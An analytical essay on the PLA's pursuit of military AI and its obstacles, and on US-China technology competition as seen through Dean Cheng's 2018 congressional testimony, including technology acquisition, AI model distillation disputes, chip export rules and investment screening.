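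Rounds gave no details, and members of Congress who want more military spending have a reason to sound alarmed. But he presumably has access to classified briefings, so the remark deserves some weight. It fits Cheng's reading well, because the AI is speeding up the kind of targeting network that PLA authors have wanted since the early 2000s. Cheng says very little about what PLA authors hope will come after that, and Kania's work is the better guide to it.

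### What stands in the PLA's way

PLA authors have not always been confident about AI. In *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, Dahm (2020) wrote that the Chinese military believed it was losing the AI competition to the United States and Russia. The inclusion of Russia looks odd now, and may reflect PLA anxieties more than the state of Russian AI.

A few years later, Lee found in *Overtaking on the Curve* that China clearly understood AI's military importance and had a well-funded system for developing it. Yet most Chinese analysts, and many foreign ones, judged that the PLA was far from any revolutionary use of AI and still struggling with institutional reform. This judgement is now a few years old, and Rounds's remark suggests that at least part of it may be out of date.

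Data is the most basic problem. Scharre told the 2018 hearing that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, needs large volumes of it. China has plenty of data on shoppers and commuters, but the PLA has no recent combat data of its own. Exercises and simulations can fill part of the gap if the records are accurate. The falsified training and maintenance records that *Peace Disease* describes would be a worse problem for an AI system than for an experienced officer, who might suspect that something was wrong.

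*China's Military AI Wish List* (CSET, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. These requests offer some evidence of what the PLA is trying to fix. They are better evidence of its priorities than a textbook because the PLA intends to spend money on them. They are still only requests, however, and an armed force usually asks for things it does not yet have or needs more of.

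Officers also have to trust the machines. Cheng discussed this in 2018, but only for the American armed forces. Asked about creating an AI centre in the Pentagon, he said that prizes for private companies and lighter regulation would do more good than another bureaucracy under the same purchasing rules. He said the services were already resisting drones, a fairly mature technology, and that a new centre would not make officers happy to accept "a model 700 in my command post".

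PLA officers could be just as reluctant, and they have less experience to check a machine's advice against. But an officer who has never fought and fears punishment for a mistake may find it safer to follow the computer.

Party control over command makes this harder. According to *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026), the *PLA Daily* has promised for years that AI will not replace commanders, but that promise may no longer hold. The main attraction of AI in command is speed. If a commander, a commissar and sometimes the civilian leadership must approve each action, the PLA loses much of that speed. If they approve a set of rules in advance and let the system act, they are trusting software with decisions that the Party has been reluctant to leave to its own officers.

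AI could also strengthen the Party's control. A system that gave leaders in Beijing the same picture as a commander at the front, with a recommended course of action, would help them overrule that commander. This might appeal to Xi, given his purges of senior commanders. The system would also make the PLA more dependent on its links to Beijing, which are among the first things an enemy would attack.

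## Technological competition with the United States

Chinese leaders want better satellites, chips and AI for reasons that go well beyond the PLA. Cheng (2018) explained those reasons in *China's High Technology Challenge to the United States*, written testimony for a House Oversight subcommittee that September. He drew on the idea of "comprehensive national power", which Chinese officials and scholars use to compare countries.

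### Comprehensive national power

The term means a state's total strength. Cheng took his definition from a think tank associated with China's Ministry of State Security. The definition counts economics, military affairs, science and technology, education, resources and influence, and Cheng also lists political unity and diplomatic standing. He gives no weights or scores, so the idea is more useful as a guide to what Chinese leaders care about than as a way to measure national strength. According to Cheng, one lesson Chinese leaders took from the Soviet collapse was that Moscow had put too much into its armed forces and neglected everything else.

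In this scheme, science adds to both economic and military strength. Cheng told a House Armed Services subcommittee in January 2018 that Chinese leaders believe a country with a strong scientific base can choose its industries and earn more from them, while a country with a weak one ends up as a subcontractor. A strong base also gives the armed forces better weapons. A smaller benefit, Cheng adds, is that visible scientific success makes China a more attractive partner and may deter enemies, who will assume that Chinese weapons are advanced too.

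Chinese analysts also think that steel and electricity mattered most to a country's power in the industrial age, but that its strength now depends increasingly on how quickly and accurately it can gather, move and use information. This requires many capabilities, since information technology draws on software, chip design, batteries, satellites, undersea cables and management of the radio spectrum.

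The Heritage Foundation report *Assessing Beijing’s Power* (Cheng, Lohman and colleagues, 2020) describes a Chinese policy of "informational mercantilism", under which China restricts the foreign information that reaches its people while seeking access to foreign intellectual property and foreign public opinion.

In September 2018 Cheng expected the competition to stay mostly peaceful. Chinese leaders regarded the first two decades of the century as a "period of strategic opportunity", when a major war was unlikely and China could catch up. Those decades have passed, but the larger goal is set for the middle of the century. Cheng quotes Xi Jinping's prediction to the 2017 Party Congress that China would by then be a global leader in comprehensive national power and international influence.

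### How China acquires technology

The oldest route on Cheng's list is state-funded research. In March 1986 four scientists with ties to China's military industries urged Deng Xiaoping, then the country's leader, to invest in high technology so that China could compete with the Soviet Union and the West. Deng approved Plan 863, which funded fields such as automation, lasers, information technology and aerospace. Later programmes paid for basic research and better universities. A national plan issued in 2006 made "indigenous innovation" a goal and set a target of spending 2.5 percent of GDP on research and development by 2020. The 2006 plan's large projects included advanced chips, large aircraft and exploration of the Moon. In 2016 the government merged Plan 863 and several other programmes into one.

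Foreign companies also supply technology, often as a condition of entering the Chinese market. In many high-technology sectors they had to form a joint venture with a Chinese partner, which gained access to their processes and patents. Cheng warned at the September hearing, recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *Countering China* (2018), that the Chinese side may also staff the venture's personnel department and so decide whom it hires. China also encouraged foreign companies to open research centres, for example by offering drug companies with local operations faster approval of new medicines.

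China could also buy foreign companies outright. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a government body, can block purchases that threaten national security. Cheng thought this had pushed Chinese buyers towards Europe, where they bought the German robot maker Kuka in 2016 for 4.4 billion euros and the French chip company Linxens in 2018.

Cheng argued that China's use of measures such as technical standards was harder to counter than theft because it appeared to rely on legal and market methods. His example was a system China announced in 2009 for rating products by how much of their innovation was Chinese. China planned to use the ratings to guide government purchasing, but backed down after foreign governments and companies objected. The system was closer to a purchasing preference than to a technical standard, but the argument applies to both.

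Cheng's evidence for espionage includes the 2014 US indictment of five PLA officers for hacking American victims in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries. Prosecutors said the officers took information that would help Chinese competitors, including state-owned companies. If so, the PLA was gathering commercial as well as military secrets.

### How far China depends on others

Cheng told Congress in January 2018 that China was "increasingly an innovator" and did not depend on stealing technology. That September he told the House Oversight Committee that it would be "a horrible mistake" to think China would inevitably fall behind if the theft stopped.

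Some of the evidence Cheng gave in January 2018 was accurate. Chinese scientists were the first to test cells modified with the gene-editing tool CRISPR in a human patient. But he also listed a landing on the far side of the Moon among the "firsts" China had already achieved, when the spacecraft had not yet launched. It landed in January 2019.

Cheng was less careful about the Micius satellite, launched in 2016. He called it "the first quantum computer on a satellite", then two pages later correctly called it a communications satellite. Micius helps people exchange encryption keys by sending them particles of light in quantum states. It does not do quantum computing, so it is not evidence of the Chinese "advances in quantum computing" that Cheng went on to mention. In his spoken statement the same day, he described the satellite correctly.

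His claim about supercomputers was accurate but soon out of date. In November 2017 the two fastest machines in the Top500 ranking were Chinese and the fastest American one came fifth, but by June 2018 an American machine, Summit, was in first place. The part of his claim about Sunway TaihuLight, the Chinese machine that had led the ranking, is more lasting because the machine used only Chinese-made processors. This showed that China could design a capable processor for a state project, but not that Chinese companies could do without foreign chips.

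Research spending grew roughly as planned. According to official Chinese figures, it was about 2.4 percent of GDP in 2020, just short of the target, and a little over 2.5 percent in 2022. Members of Congress at the 2018 hearings repeated forecasts that China might overtake the United States in total research spending by 2019, but it did not. Spending is also a poor measure of results. William Carter of CSIS told the House Armed Services Committee in January 2018 that much Chinese investment in AI companies would probably not pay off.

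The best evidence against a strong version of the claim is Cheng's own statement, in September 2018, that China "remains heavily dependent on foreign sources" in key technologies. Earlier that year the United States had announced a seven-year ban on selling components to ZTE, China's second-largest telecommunications company, and it soon became clear that the ban would effectively put the company out of business. Cheng added that PetroChina and other large state-owned companies also relied on Western technology.

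These statements are compatible, since a country can lead in satellites and still need to import chips. But they show how modest the January claim was. Cheng argued against the belief that China was "wholly dependent" on other people's innovations, and a few real inventions are enough to refute that. His list of "firsts" does not show how much China's progress would slow without foreign technology.

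Two disputes in 2026 bear on that question. The first concerns "distillation", which means training an AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. A company still needs good engineers and a lot of computing power to use it, so distillation is compatible with Cheng's claim. If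 the US official is right, though, Chinese AI companies depend on American research more than their results suggest.

The second dispute is about chips. Chinese AI companies had been using advanced Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting them in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, a law firm, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). The Chinese AI company Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

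Like ZTE, Moonshot is a capable Chinese company that relies on a foreign component it cannot easily replace. But Moonshot expects to slow down, whereas ZTE faced collapse. That fits Cheng's view that China would keep advancing under pressure, and it also suggests that pressure on chips could give the United States some time.

### Competing with an entire society

Cheng's second claim in January 2018 was that "China is competing with its entire society". The armed forces help Chinese companies, and civilians and companies help the armed forces and security services. His main evidence was a passage in the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* on the people who would fight in computer networks. Cheng listed three classes:

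- specialised military units for network attack and defence
- specialists from civilian agencies, such as the Ministry of State Security and the Ministry of Public Security, who work with military permission
- civilian volunteers whom the state mobilises and organises.

This is good evidence that PLA authors expect civilians to take part in network warfare. It does not show how many volunteers the PLA could call on or how useful they would be, and it is weak evidence about Chinese business. Cheng's view of business relied on a Council on Foreign Relations conference report, in which one participant saw "little functional distinction" between private and state-owned firms. Cheng concluded that American policymakers should treat many private Chinese companies as acting at the government's behest.

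He put it more carefully in September, telling the House Oversight Committee that all Chinese companies were "state-influenced". They might not work directly for the state, but they would not refuse it as Google had refused to continue with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse video. He also said that Chinese entrepreneurs wanted to make money like entrepreneurs anywhere, and warned against treating every Chinese student as a potential agent. This version is more convincing, because a company can pursue its own profits for years and still have no safe way to refuse when an official asks for its data.

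China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to serve military and civilian needs from one industrial and scientific base. Paul Scharre told the House Armed Services Committee that the policy gave China "major advantages" in turning commercial AI into military systems, while the Pentagon struggled to work with companies outside the traditional defence industry.

The lunar programme shows how such a shared base can work. Landing on the far side of the Moon serves science and brings China prestige, but it also trains engineers and requires rockets, tracking and a relay satellite, all of which have military uses. Cheng told the same committee that China ran its space programme "pretty much through the military", so he opposed closer American cooperation with it, even in science.

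Space is an easy case for military-civil fusion because the main Chinese space companies belong to the state and have long served both military and civilian customers. A private AI company may not want to hand over its best software, wait years for a contract or accept the secrecy of military work. Scharre described American companies' complaints about slow purchasing, red tape, intellectual property and low profits, and Chinese companies probably share some of them. The witnesses in January 2018 did not name a commercial AI product that the PLA had adopted. Scharre came closest with BGI, a genetics company that had partnerships with military research institutes. Military-civil fusion is a Party goal, but judging how well the policy works requires evidence from contracts and equipment in service.

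Treating every Chinese company as an arm of the state also has drawbacks. In 2017 China accounted for about a third of world semiconductor sales, and American companies made a little over half of the sales there, according to the industry association's testimony to the House Oversight Committee. Those companies spent about a fifth of their revenue on research, so a broad ban on dealing with Chinese customers would reduce funding for the research that keeps them ahead. The association had an interest in making this argument, but the arithmetic is sound. Blanket suspicion could also drive away Chinese scientists who would otherwise have stayed in the United States, and it makes the companies that actually work for the PLA harder for investigators to identify.

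### What Cheng recommends

Cheng generally advises the United States to compete with China without copying it. In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee in January 2018, he recommended following the example of President Eisenhower, who in Cheng's view had met the Soviet challenge with tax policy and incentives for private companies instead of central direction. Cheng and three co-authors took the same position in a 2020 report, rejecting both containment and industrial policy and preferring cases at the World Trade Organization to tariffs. Because the report has four authors and more than fifty recommendations, it is weaker evidence of Cheng's own views than his testimony.

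In September 2018 Cheng told the House Oversight Committee that the United States should treat stolen technology like any other stolen goods and use RICO, the American law against organised crime, to prosecute people who dealt in it. He wanted executives at American subsidiaries to fear losing their own houses and cars, so that they would have a reason to check where their technology came from. He also called for security standards for internet-connected household devices and limits on the data they send to China.

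Cheng said in January that CFIUS reviewed foreign purchases of existing American companies but could miss a venture capital fund registered in New York or Delaware that invested Chinese money in start-ups. He suggested a new body, perhaps inside the Securities and Exchange Commission, to find out who was behind such funds and joint ventures. It might also have the power to judge their investments. He wanted the United States to share its experience with investment screening with allies such as Germany and Japan, because a buyer whom one country turns away may try another.

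Later that year Congress extended CFIUS's powers to more investments in critical technology. Cheng called the idea behind the law "vital and essential" but doubted that CFIUS was the right body for the job without more staff. The 2020 report called for Congress to fund CFIUS properly and for most Chinese investment to remain welcome. It also recommended that CFIUS block investment by companies with a history of making products with "known vulnerabilities". That test is far too broad as written, since almost every large software company would fail it.

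Cheng has said little about export controls. In January 2018 he warned the House Armed Services Committee that officials have every incentive to add technologies to a control list and none to remove them, and that too much regulation could strangle the industries it was meant to protect. At the same hearing he said that American arms export rules had succeeded in limiting China's access to the satellite launch market. One sentence in the 2020 report supports controls on exports to Huawei and ZTE for security reasons.

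Cheng drew his most useful suggestion on the subject from the ZTE case, which he thought had surprised officials in both countries. He told the House Oversight Committee that the United States needed to learn where Chinese companies depended on foreign supplies. He cited a state-owned dredging company that had used imported equipment to build islands in the South China Sea and would need foreign spare parts. He questioned why the United States and its allies allowed such sales to continue.

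A map of weak points could easily become the kind of list he had warned about in January. Each ban also has a drawback, because China can see from it which product to learn to make next. Cheng did not say how to choose between using a weak point now and saving it for a crisis. None of these statements deals with AI chips, but his warning about lists would count against broad controls on chips, while his argument about dredging equipment would support narrow ones.
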